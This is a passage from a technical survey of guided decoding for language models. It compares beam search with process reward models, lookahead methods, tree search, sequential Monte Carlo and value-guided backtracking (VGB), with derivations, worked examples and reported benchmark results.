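The main result, an average improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search, is harder to take at face value because the gains are relative and depend heavily on two competition sets of 30 problems each. On one of these sets, Phi-3.5-mini's score doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a difference of between one and two problems.

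Joo and Klabjan also added independent noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. At a noise level of 1.0, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin lost 1.4%. This is a little surprising, since the penalty is meant for errors that similar prefixes share. Maximin probably held up better because it relies less on the exact ranking of scores, whatever causes the errors. Drawing prefixes at random, with better odds for higher scores, also reduces this reliance. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of steps that kept a viable prefix by up to 11.8 percentage points.

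### Scorers that gain from beam search

If unreliable prefix scores are what holds guided search back, a scorer with better prefix scores should benefit from it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained one that allows for recovery from mistakes. For each new step, the model estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The score $g_t$, the probability that the solution contains no unresolved error, then follows from the previous score:

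$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

For example, if the previous score is 0.9, the probability of a break is 0.2 and the probability of a repair is 0.3, the new score is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$. The score starts at 1. Each score depends on all the earlier steps, so training on whether the final answer is correct also adjusts the estimates for those steps. This let the researchers combine a small number of human step labels with many cheaper labels for complete solutions.

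The best-of-N and beam search results on MATH-500 use the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which solves 65.8% of the problems with a single unguided solution. The best-of-N figures are averages over five values of N, from 8 to 128 solutions. The beam searches kept four prefixes and drew 16 to 48 candidates per step.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels only | 76.0% | 59.8–62.3% |
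| Trained on final answers only | 77.9% | 73.1–75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 79.9% | 74.0–75.8% |
| Break-and-repair scorer | 78.3% | 76.0–79.8% |

The scorer in the first row raised accuracy by about ten points when it chose among complete solutions, but lowered it by several points when it guided each step. For this base model, the break-and-repair scorer was slightly worse than Qwen's PRM at choosing complete solutions but better at guiding beam search. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 16 to 48 raised accuracy from 76.0% to 79.8% with the break-and-repair scorer, but by only one point with Qwen's PRM.

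These results show that better training can close the gap with best-of-N. They don't establish that beam search is better, because the two methods had different budgets. Allowing for repairs contributed to the improvement. When Gan, Zhou and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, beam search accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average over two problem sets. This also suggests that strictly dividing prefixes into viable and non-viable leaves out something useful, since solutions do recover from mistakes.

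Using an older process reward model, a beam of four and 16 candidates per step, Dalal and colleagues also raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. But they compared the search with a single solution. Best-of-16 would be a more demanding baseline, and Cinquin and colleagues' results suggest that it might do as well as the search.

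A program can also do part of the scorer's work. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the base model writes each step as a formal operation on named quantities. A checker rejects steps with wrong arithmetic, mismatched types or inconsistent units, and a PRM ranks the rest. The PRM's training examples include steps that pass the checker but use the wrong quantity, such as an initial velocity in place of a final one. On competition problems, this raised accuracy from 81.0% to 82.6% with a beam of 8 and from 82.3% to 84.2% with a beam of 16. The PRM also had 28% fewer steps to score, which let the researchers widen the beam. They report further gains from this, but give inconsistent figures for how much wider the beam could be.

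Joo and Klabjan's bound suggests why such a checker helps. If the checker removes half of the 14 non-viable candidates in the example, the bound on the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.19, even though the PRM is no more accurate. The approach works only for steps that a program can check.

Theory also gives some grounds for optimism. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that filters candidates before pruning the beam. One variant returns the most probable of the final solutions, and its guarantee does not require an accurate reward model. But this variant treats the most probable solution as the best, and in machine translation the most probable output was often empty.

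### Responses without a correct answer

An open-ended response has no answer key, so viability needs another standard. A prefix could be called viable if at least one completion reaches a chosen reward threshold. In the two-opening example, both openings are viable at a threshold of 5, but only B is viable at a threshold of 8. Like the best-completion value, this viability label ignores how rare the good completion is, whereas the soft value takes that into account.

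A scorer can overrate an opening by chance, whether or not the opening is viable. Suppose 16 openings differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent noise of the same size. If both are normally distributed, the highest score is on average 2.50 above the mean, but only half of that lead reflects true quality and the rest is noise.

Multiplying survival probabilities across steps carries over less well to open-ended text. In mathematics, the probabilities multiply because one wrong choice can reduce the final reward to zero. A dull first paragraph only makes an essay somewhat worse, and the losses from several such choices are closer to a sum. Safety is a partial exception, because each step risks adding usable instructions for causing harm, which a later refusal would not remove.

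Errors shared among candidates may be more of a problem outside mathematics. A reward model that scores long or confident answers too highly can make the same error on many different responses. Maximin selection protects against errors that similar texts share, but a bias towards length can affect texts that have little else in common, and adding variety to the beam would then do little to help.

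It is also harder to tell whether an error comes from the scorer or the base model. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, the answer key showed that good solutions existed among the eight and that the PRM had missed them. For an essay, people would have to read all eight candidates to find this out. Dalal and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes less work to check, the margin between the two highest scores. When they used the model's own confidence as the score on biology questions, this margin was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one case, the search chose a wrong path over a correct one by a margin of 0.009. For open-ended responses, though, a small margin may only mean that two candidates are equally good.

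## Looking ahead before choosing a step

The guided searches in mathematics scored each step as soon as the base model had written it. A wrong step often looks fine at that point, and the problems it causes become visible only a few steps later. Lookahead first generates trial continuations of the candidate steps, known as rollouts, and then uses their outcomes to choose a step.

### Predictive-Decoding

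Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, borrowed from model predictive control, a method for running industrial plants. A controller plans several moves ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. In their method, Predictive-Decoding, a move is a reasoning step, a line of code or an agent's action. Each round has four parts:

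1. Sample $K$ continuations of the current prefix from the base model, each containing the next step and up to $T_0$ further steps.
2. Give each continuation a score $J_k$ and a weight $w_k=e^{J_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature.
3. Draw one continuation with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Commit to its first step and start again from there.

By default, the method scores a continuation by the probability that the base model assigns to it. This requires no reward model, though a reward can be used as the score instead. With $\tau=0.1$, a continuation that scores 0.9 is 20 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.6.

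One example shows the kind of mistake that looking ahead is meant to prevent. GPT-3.5 had to find a bowl in a simulated room and look at it under a lamp. On the way, it came to a shelf with a phone on it and picked up the phone, which was a natural step at that point. It could carry only one object, so it was stuck when it found the bowl. In mathematics, Llama 3 8B gave the first wrong step of a solution about the same score as correct steps, and the scores did not separate until a few steps later.

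The algorithm is better than the formula that Ma and colleagues derive for it. Their formula exponentiates the average score of a step's continuations, which corresponds to using the expected value. The algorithm exponentiates each score before combining them, so as $K$ grows, the probability of choosing a step approaches the one the soft value gives. If the rollouts ran to the end of the response and the score were the reward, the method would sample from the whole-response target in the limit of large $K$. With short rollouts and few samples, it only approximates that target.

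The method also keeps a pool of earlier rollouts and reuses those that begin with the chosen steps. Without the pool, it might choose a step because of one excellent continuation and then fail to find that continuation again. With eight samples per step, the pool raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 49.4% to 57.3%.

The table compares Predictive-Decoding with a single ordinary attempt. The model answers the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH by writing a short program. MBPP is another programming test. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text simulation, and PDDL has planning puzzles and games.

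| Task | Model | Ordinary | Predictive-Decoding | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 22× |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 34.0% | 22× |
| HumanEval | Llama 3 8B | 44.3% | 57.3% | 26× |
| MBPP | Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 38.4% | 26× |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 45.2% | 47.6% | 26× |
| MBPP | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 38.6% | 34.0% | 26× |
| ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.4% | 44.0% | 52× |
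| PDDL | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0% | 38.3% | 52× |

The gain on ALFWorld is by far the largest, perhaps because an agent can't undo an action, such as picking up the phone, by writing a correction. The gains in mathematics look less impressive when compared with other ways to use computation. On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight ordinary solutions reached 80.9%, beating Predictive-Decoding with about a third of the computation. On MATH, the vote reached only 31.8%.

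Predictive-Decoding, with a process reward model as its scorer, reached 87.9% on GSM8K using 33 times the computation of a single attempt, and 89.9% using 64 times. Best-of-8 with the same scorer reached 85.9% using 8 times the computation of a single attempt. When Ma and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation, best-of-N levelled off while their method kept improving. The plot uses 189 problems, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is moderate evidence that lookahead overtakes best-of-N when the computation budget is large.

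### Tree search with a saved value network

Unlike Predictive-Decoding, Monte Carlo tree search uses earlier results to decide where to search next. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models fine-tuned with PPO. PPO also trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the expected final reward of an unfinished response. Developers usually discard this network after training, but Liu and colleagues kept it to guide the search.

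Before choosing each token, the search builds a tree whose branches are possible continuations. It repeats four stages, typically 50 times:

- **Select.** Starting at the current prefix, follow the branch with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(sa)}$$
until reaching a prefix the search has not yet examined. $Q$ is the branch's estimated reward so far, $\pi$ is the language model's probability and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours branches that are probable but little explored, and $c$ sets its strength.
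- **Expand.** Add the most probable next tokens as new branches.
- **Evaluate.** Ask the value network for the expected reward of the new prefix.
- **Back up.** Update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the start.

The search then chooses a token based on how often it visited each one. It does not generate complete rollouts, because the value network estimates their outcome.

The averages can differ from the network's estimates because they depend on how often the search visits each continuation. In the two-opening example, an exact value network would rate A at 5 and B at 3.6. If the search explores B far enough to find the ending worth 10, it returns to that ending more and more often, and B's average rises above A's. The estimate moves from the expected value towards the best-completion value, but only if $c$ is large enough to make the search return to B after a low first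 estimate.

When the task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, the success rate rose from 52% with ordinary sampling to 87%. For the reverse task, it rose from 65% to 91%. Best-of-50 brought almost no improvement on either task, but Liu and colleagues ranked its candidates with the value network instead of the reward, which makes it a weak baseline. On dialogue prompts, the average reward rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.75.

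On those dialogue prompts, using the value network to score candidate tokens directly, without a tree, lowered the average reward to 0.89. Keeping the tree but replacing the value network with the reward model gave 1.70, slightly below the reward without search. Liu and colleagues estimate that the tree search takes $2S$ times as much computation as ordinary generation for $S$ visits per token, or 100 times as much with 50 visits, although part of each tree can be reused for the next token. The process-reward tree search in mathematics was similarly compute-intensive and brought no clear gain over best-of-8.

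### Completions by an aligned model

If guidance will steer the rest of the response, a rollout by the unguided base model gives a misleading forecast. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, let a model that has already been fine-tuned for the reward write the rollouts. Their method takes ten candidates for the next token from the aligned model, has that model complete the response once from each, and scores the results with the reward model. It then draws a token with probability proportional to

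$$\pi_{\text{aligned}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r/\alpha},$$

where $r$ is the reward of the completed response and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the two-opening example, if a model that follows the whole-response target at temperature 1 writes the completions, the average reward is 5.76 for A and 9.99 for B. The forecast therefore favours B, whereas completions by the base model favour A. But the formula counts the reward twice, because the aligned model is already more likely to choose B. With average rewards in the exponent and $\alpha=1$, the chance of choosing B rises from the target's 95% to 99.9%. This is harmless here, but the double counting happens at every token, so the upper bound that Chakraborty and colleagues prove for the KL divergence from the base model grows with the length of the response.

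They also prove that the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best policy from the base model, where $\beta$ is the temperature used to train the aligned model. If a single best response has base probability $p$, that divergence is $\log(1/p)$. For a 100-token response where each token has probability 0.5, the divergence is about 69, so the guarantee is weak unless $\beta$ is very small.

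GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as those of the aligned model alone for 70% to 77% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and at least as good as those of an approximate version of Controlled Decoding for 65% to 67%. In one comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues treat best-of-N as the ideal, and their method narrows the gap to it but does not close it.

Sometimes the only available aligned model was trained for a different reward, $r'$. The method then weights each completion by a factor proportional to $e^{(r-r')/\beta}$, which corrects for the difference on average. With $\beta=0.1$, a difference of one point changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000, so a correction based on a single completion can be very erratic. In the reported experiments, the correction still gave higher average rewards than using the completions without it.

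### Scores from inside the model

Running a separate reward model on every rollout is slow. In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) added a small reward channel to each layer of Llama 3 8B, about 36 million parameters in total, so that the model estimates the final reward with every token it writes. They trained the channel on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each response by the average of its token scores. As with Hu and colleagues' alternative scorer, this training does not determine the individual prefix scores.

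The search generates two alternative segments of ten tokens, then two ten-token continuations of each. It compares the estimated rewards at the ends of the four paths and commits to the first ten tokens of the best one. The two continuations of the chosen alternative carry over to the next round, so each later round adds only four new segments. Generation therefore produces about four times as many tokens as usual. A computer can generate the segments at each level in parallel, so the delay depends mainly on the depth of the tree. Zhang and colleagues estimate a threefold delay for a tree three levels deep with four branches at each point, despite its 64 paths.

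With the language model unchanged, the search beat greedy decoding on 79.7% of general instructions. DPO fine-tuning beat greedy decoding on 82.6%, and the two methods combined beat it on 89.4%. The same reward model that labelled the training pairs for both methods also judged the responses, so these percentages measure how often that model preferred them. People might prefer them less often.

### A weighted population of prefixes

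Sequential Monte Carlo maintains many prefixes at once, each with a weight. It starts with, say, 16 empty responses. In each round, the base model extends every prefix by a block, and the procedure multiplies the prefix's weight by a factor that depends on the reward of the new text. After a while, a few prefixes hold most of the weight. The procedure measures this by the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

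where the weights $W_i$ add up to one. Sixteen equal weights give 16. Four weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, the procedure resamples. It draws a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so heavy prefixes appear several times and light ones tend to disappear, and then makes all the weights equal again.

Resampling is less severe than the cut in beam search, because a low-scoring prefix can still survive and its expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. But resampling is still a commitment, made at random, because a prefix that receives no copies is lost even if later text would have raised its score. If the procedure makes 16 independent draws, a prefix of average weight disappears with probability $(15/16)^{16}$, or 36%, and one with half the average weight disappears 60% of the time.

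The weights therefore need to include the effect of future rewards. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate this lookahead term with $J$ rollouts. If rewards enter the weights as exponentials, the estimate is

$$\hat L(s)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j/\beta},$$

where $R_j$ is the further reward that rollout $j$ earns. Like the weights in Predictive-Decoding, it averages after exponentiating, so it estimates a soft value. They prove that the exact term gives the best possible forecast of a prefix's final weight, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error. Weights without it have an additional error that depends on how far the true term is from 1. Weights with the estimate have an additional error that shrinks in proportion to $1/J$.

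The working algorithm uses much less lookahead than the theory. It resamples according to the rewards collected so far. It looks ahead only afterwards, when it proposes a new last block for each low-reward duplicate and compares the old and new versions using two rollouts each. The probability of accepting the new block depends on this comparison. This step restores some variety and can repair the latest block, but it can't bring back an opening that resampling has already removed.

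Despite this, the results are strong. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval and MATH-500.

| Model and test | One attempt | Best-of-N | Prefix weights only | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 60.9% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5% | 43.3% | 62.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 36.2% | 42.0% | 51.6% | 60.4% |

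The last two columns use the same rewards, so the difference between them is more informative. It reflects both looking ahead and redrawing weak blocks, because the simpler version does neither. The comparison with best-of-N is less fair. On programming problems, the reward came partly from running unit tests, but in a plot of accuracy against tokens, the best-of-N candidates were ranked by their probability. With the same tests, best-of-N could have returned any candidate that passed. In that plot, which covers 82 problems, the lookahead version reached 94% accuracy at about 144,000 tokens per problem, while the other two methods levelled off at 73%.

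### What lookahead costs

Suppose that each committed step has $b$ tokens and that the procedure considers $K$ candidates, with $M$ rollouts of $L$ tokens from each. One committed step then requires $K(b+ML)$ tokens. A response of $T$ tokens has $T/b$ steps, so the total is

$$TK\Big(1+\frac{ML}{b}\Big).$$

Best-of-N generates $NT$ tokens, so the two cost the same when $N=K(1+ML/b)$.

| Step | Candidates | Rollouts each | Lookahead | Best-of-N of equal cost |
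|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10 | 1 | 20 tokens | $N=210$ |
| 32 tokens | 8 | 1 | 64 tokens | $N=24$ |
| 32 tokens | 8 | 4 | 64 tokens | $N=72$ |

Looking ahead at every token takes a great deal of computation because each rollout informs the choice of only one token. Transfer Q* is an extreme case because its rollouts run to the end of the response. With ten candidates per token, a 128-token response requires generating 82,560 tokens, enough for best-of-n sampling with 645 full responses. This way of counting overstates the computation when rollouts reach the end of the response early or when the procedure reuses them. For Predictive-Decoding on HumanEval, with eight samples and six further steps, it gives 56 times the computation of one attempt, but the measured figure was 26 times.

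The formula also leaves out reward model calls and latency. Best-of-N runs the reward model once per response, whereas lookahead may run it on $KM$ texts at every step. With enough hardware, best-of-N takes no longer than generating a single response. Lookahead must finish its rollouts before committing to each step, so it takes about $1+L/b$ times as long unless it reuses those rollouts.

Whether lookahead is worth the extra computation depends on the structure of the response. In the two-opening example, suppose lookahead draws eight openings, finishes each once and keeps the opening of the best result. It then draws eight more endings for that opening and returns the best of these and the original ending. This takes 24 openings and endings in total, as many as best-of-12. Lookahead averages a reward of 8.28, compared with 8.86 for best-of-12. If lookahead discards the original ending,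 its average falls to 7.51.

Suppose a response consists of ten such pairs of choices in sequence and the rewards add up. Lookahead to the end of each pair still averages 8.28 per pair, with the same relative amount of computation. Best-of-12 averages only about 5.6 per pair, because it picks among twelve complete responses that each mix good and bad pairs. Lookahead is therefore worth the computation in long responses when the quality of each part can be judged within the horizon. When the outcome becomes clear only at the end, the rollouts have to be nearly complete responses, and it is hard to do better than choosing the best of them.

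### When rollouts mislead

A horizon that is too short can miss the consequence that matters. If the rollouts in the two-opening example stopped before the ending, the procedure would be back to scoring openings. A horizon that works well on one task may help little on another. On HumanEval, looking one step ahead gave Predictive-Decoding an accuracy of 45.1%, barely above the 44.3% of an ordinary attempt. Two steps gave 48.8%, four gave 52.4% and six gave 57.3%. On GSM8K, one step already gave 77.0%, and six added only 1.5 points.

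Long rollouts are also noisier, because their scores depend on many choices besides the one being evaluated. Suppose a response has ten independent parts that matter equally. The reward of a single complete rollout then has a correlation of 0.32 with the quality of the first part. Averaging the rewards of nine rollouts that share the same first part raises the correlation to 0.71.

How rollouts are combined matters as much as how many there are. With one base-model rollout from each opening, the procedure ranks B above A 20% of the time. With eight from each, plain averages rank B above A only about 13% of the time, and more rollouts would lower this further because A has the higher expected value. Averaging the exponentials at temperature 1 ranks B above A whenever at least one of B's eight rollouts reaches the ending worth 10, which happens 83% of the time. If that ending had a probability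 of one in a thousand, reaching it 83% of the time would take about 1,800 rollouts.

Hu and colleagues say the lookahead in Transfer Q* takes a lot of computation and has high variance, and their test results are consistent with this. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Transfer Q* raised the average reward on harmful requests from −6.47 to −4.52 but lowered it on ordinary instructions from 1.81 to −2.94. A small Llama model showed the same pattern, though its reward on ordinary instructions fell less. Their own trained value model raised the reward on both kinds of prompts without any rollouts. The test used 100 prompts of each kind and did not vary the number of rollouts, so it doesn't establish that variance caused the drop on ordinary instructions.

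Rollouts can also describe a future that will not happen. Ma and colleagues found that models acting as agents often mispredicted how their surroundings would respond, for example by predicting that a fridge would contain the apple they were looking for. The correlation between GPT-3.5's assessments of 152 partial attempts at ALFWorld tasks and human ratings was 0.13 without lookahead, 0.29 with predicted continuations and 0.52 with continuations in the real simulator. Most of the errors were too optimistic. In text generation, the mismatch can instead come from using a different model for the rollouts. Completions by an aligned model make opening B look excellent, but B is the worse choice if the base model then finishes the response unguided.

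Even perfect lookahead predicts only the reward model's score, which can be wrong. Suppose the response scored at 10 in the example is really worth 0. The average true reward is then 3.3 without guidance, 4.62 with guidance by expected values, which usually opens with A, and 0.29 with the whole-response target, which nearly always opens with B. Guidance by expected values does better because it is short-sighted and fails to find the response that the reward model overrates, much as a narrow beam in translation fails to find the empty output.

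The lookahead experiments hint at this. In Streaming Looking Ahead, a deeper tree improved the results but a wider one could make them worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the token scores. Because the reward model itself judged the results, that test shows the search exploiting errors in the estimate of the reward but can't reveal errors in the reward itself. Human ratings of the PPO tree search come closer to revealing those. When the goal was a negative tone, raters found the searched text more negative than ordinary samples in 47% of comparisons and less negative in 29%. But they found it less relevant to the prompt in 50% and more relevant in 30%, and it was also less fluent more often than not. The reward for that task measured only tone, not relevance.

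## Going back on earlier choices

Lookahead gives a procedure a better forecast before it chooses, but the choice is still final. Another approach is to let the procedure erase text it has already written. Rohatgi and colleagues developed one such method, value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB). Their starting point was that scoring errors can ruin token-by-token sampling even when each error is small.

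### How small errors build up

Let $W(s)=e^{F(s)/\beta}$ be the exponentiated soft value of a prefix $s$, and let $\hat W(s)$ be a scorer's estimate of it. The exact rule draws token $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,W(sa)$, and a practical sampler uses $\hat W$ instead of $W$. For pass-or-fail tasks, Rohatgi and colleagues define $W(s)$ as the probability that the base model's completion of $s$ passes, so only passing responses have any weight.

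In their first example, the base model picks each of the tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ with equal probability, and a response passes if it contains no $c$. A correct sampler therefore picks $a$ and $b$ equally often. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in $a$ by a factor of $1+\epsilon$. A sampler using this scorer picks $a$ with probability $(1+\epsilon)/(2+\epsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\epsilon=0.1$.

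This bias is hard to notice in a short response, but the surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length $H$, while random variation in their number grows only with $\sqrt H$. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, therefore grows roughly with $\epsilon\sqrt H$ until it nears its maximum of 1. A response of 1,000 tokens contains 524 a's on average instead of 500, with a standard deviation of 16, and the distance is about 0.55. At 10,000 tokens it is 0.98. The distance would be the same if the scorer overrated a at some positions and b at others, so errors in different directions wouldn't cancel.

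These responses occur in the wrong proportions, but an accuracy test would not detect this because they all still pass. At 10,000 tokens, a response with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be.

In the other example, the base model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies a response's weight in the target by $e$, so the target picks 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. Its estimates are never off by more than a factor of 1.86, but both candidates for the next token always get the same score, so guidance has no effect and the sampler picks 1 half of the time.

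Similarly, a wrong step in mathematics can score as well as a correct one until a few steps later. A late score still shows whether the previous token was a good choice, but a sampler that never goes back cannot use that information.

### Why a consistent scorer is safe

Errors can build up like this only if the scores don't fit together. A scorer is consistent if the score of every prefix equals the average score of its one-token extensions under the base model:

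$$\hat W(s)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\hat W(sa).$$

The true $W$ has this property. Any other scorer that has it is the exact $W$ for a slightly different reward, the one implied by its scores for complete responses. Token-by-token sampling with such a scorer draws exactly from the whole-response target for that reward, because the intermediate scores cancel just as the soft values do. The only remaining errors are in the scores of complete responses, and they do not accumulate.

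Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth and the scorer is consistent, the total variation distance stays below $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, apart from any error in carrying out the sampling. Without consistency, their bound is $H$ times as large, where $H$ is the number of tokens. For $\kappa=1.1$, the consistent bound is 0.44 at any length, while the bound without consistency exceeds 1 from three tokens onwards and is uninformative, since total variation distance is never more than 1.

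The scorer in the a-and-b example is inconsistent at every step, because a prefix's own score is either 1 or 1.1 times the true value, while the average score of its extensions is 1.05 times the true value. A consistent scorer could not keep favouring a by the same amount, because the overratings would multiply along the response. Five a's in a row would be enough to exceed the 10% error limit.

The scores are guaranteed to be consistent if they are defined through a second language model $\tilde\pi$, with $\hat W(sa)=\hat W(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)$. Guiding generation with these scores is equivalent to sampling from $\tilde\pi$, so the difficulty lies in training $\tilde\pi$. Most prefix scorers are instead separate networks fitted to the outcomes of finished responses, and this training does not guarantee consistency.

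### A random walk that can erase

VGB treats the possible responses as a tree. The empty response is the root, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the complete responses are the leaves. Ordinary sampling only moves away from the root. VGB adds one option, which is to erase the last token. At a prefix $s$, the options have these weights:

- erasing the last token has weight $\hat W(s)$;
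- adding token $a$ has weight $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\hat W(sa)$.

The procedure picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. It can only add at the root and only erase at a leaf. Half of the time it stays where it is, which the mathematical analysis requires. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current text if that is a complete response, and otherwise starts again. It can add and erase blocks or reasoning steps instead of tokens. The method generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

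With exact scores, the weights of all possible additions sum to $W(s)$, which is also the weight for erasing. So the walk goes back half the time, even when nothing is wrong. Errors change this probability in a useful way. With the late scorer, VGB erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 only 41% of the time, because by then the scores reflect which one it wrote.

Errors at inner nodes cancel because overrating a prefix makes it easier to enter but also easier to leave by erasing. Let the link between $s$ and $sa$ have weight $\pi_0(sa)\,\hat W(sa)$, where $\pi_0(sa)$ is the base model's probability of writing the whole prefix $sa$. Multiplying the weights of all the options at $s$ by $\pi_0(s)$ gives these link weights, so the walk always follows a link with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, it therefore uses each link equally often in both directions and visits each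 node in proportion to the total weight of its links.

A complete response $y$ has only one link, with weight $\pi_0(y)\,\hat W(y)$. If the procedure scores complete responses with the true reward, this weight equals $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the weight of $y$ in the whole-response target. The scores of inner prefixes affect how long the walk spends on unfinished text, but not the proportions in which it visits finished responses.

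In the two-opening example, VGB uses expected values as prefix scores and the true reward at the end. It starts with opening A 80% of the time, as ordinary sampling does. But it keeps returning to the root, and in the long run 95% of the complete responses it visits begin with B, the same share as in the target. It takes about 22 moves on average to reach B for the first time, not counting steps where it stays put, even though each response has only two pieces.

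### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The main theorem requires the exact reward for complete responses and prefix scores within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the truth. VGB can then get as close to the whole-response target as desired. The number of steps it needs, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$H^2(1+\epsilon)^4.$$

Larger scoring errors therefore make the method slower but not less accurate. Scores that can be off by a factor of 2 multiply the number of steps by up to 16. The factor $H^2$ arises because a walk that is equally likely to go forward or back takes about $H^2$ moves to get $H$ places away.

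The walk may also stop on unfinished text. The theorem guarantees only a chance of at least $1/(8(1+\epsilon)H)$ of ending on a complete response, so the procedure may have to run on the order of $H$ times, for a total of about $H^3$ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces the total to about $H^2$. A response of 1,000 tokens would still take about a million steps, which must run one after another. A solution with 20 reasoning steps would take about 400 steps of the walk, which is more realistic, although each may require several draws from the base model.

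Sampling complete responses until one passes is as accurate as VGB. But in the a-and-b example with 1,000 tokens, the base model avoids c only about once in $10^{176}$ attempts, so VGB is far faster. Its advantage is much smaller for short responses.

A uniform limit on errors is a strong assumption for a trained scorer. For example, a prefix with a score of zero becomes unreachable, however good its completions are. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for scores that are accurate only on average over the prefixes the target would write, without access to the true reward. This result needs about $H^5$ steps and gives a weaker guarantee. For $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, VGB could still produce the responses that make up 90% of the target's probability up to 58,000 times less often than the target would. This factor grows only linearly with length, whereas ordinary sampling can make such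 responses exponentially rare.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even this weaker assumption. A scorer fitted to the base model's responses is accurate on average over what the base model writes. But the target may favour prefixes that the base model almost never writes, and the scores for those prefixes can be worthless. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where every algorithm fails for this reason, with or without erasing.

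### Brackets, code tests and a missing letter

The experiments tested a weaker version of VGB than the one in the theorem. It stopped at the first complete response it reached, which saves time but loses the guarantee. In the two-opening example, this version opens with B only 29% of the time and barely raises the average reward, from 6.60 without erasing to 6.98.

The main test used strings of round and square brackets, which are correct if every bracket closes in the right order. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings made up mostly of square brackets, then gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets. The model completed this opening correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 responses with each method.

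Blockwise rejection sampling works like blockwise best-of-N, except that it picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its score. The table shows some of the settings tested. For the blockwise methods, the number of steps is the number of tokens generated.

| Method | Candidates, block length | Steps | Correct | Different correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
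| Token-by-token sampling | – | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise rejection sampling | 32, 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-N | 4, 1 token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Blockwise best-of-N | 32, 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Blockwise best-of-N | 8, 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | – | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | – | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Best-of-N could match VGB's accuracy, but only by repeating the same few responses. Rejection sampling kept its responses varied, but at least 30% of them were wrong. No setting of either method beat VGB on accuracy and variety together. Going back also made sense well before the end of a response, because token-by-token sampling often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth of the 17 tokens, and the average score dropped soon afterwards.

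VGB's weak point is the number of steps it needs, about 420 per correct response compared with about 29 for token-by-token sampling. Anyone with a program that checks brackets would do better to sample token by token repeatedly and discard the failures. VGB's remaining advantage is that it gives the correct responses in better proportions. A second test measured this by comparing where the opening brackets fell with where they fall in the target distribution. Over 12 prompts, VGB lowered the average error from 0.39 to 0.25. But it took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for sampling complete responses until one passed, which has no such error. This exact method is still practical at a length of 17 tokens.

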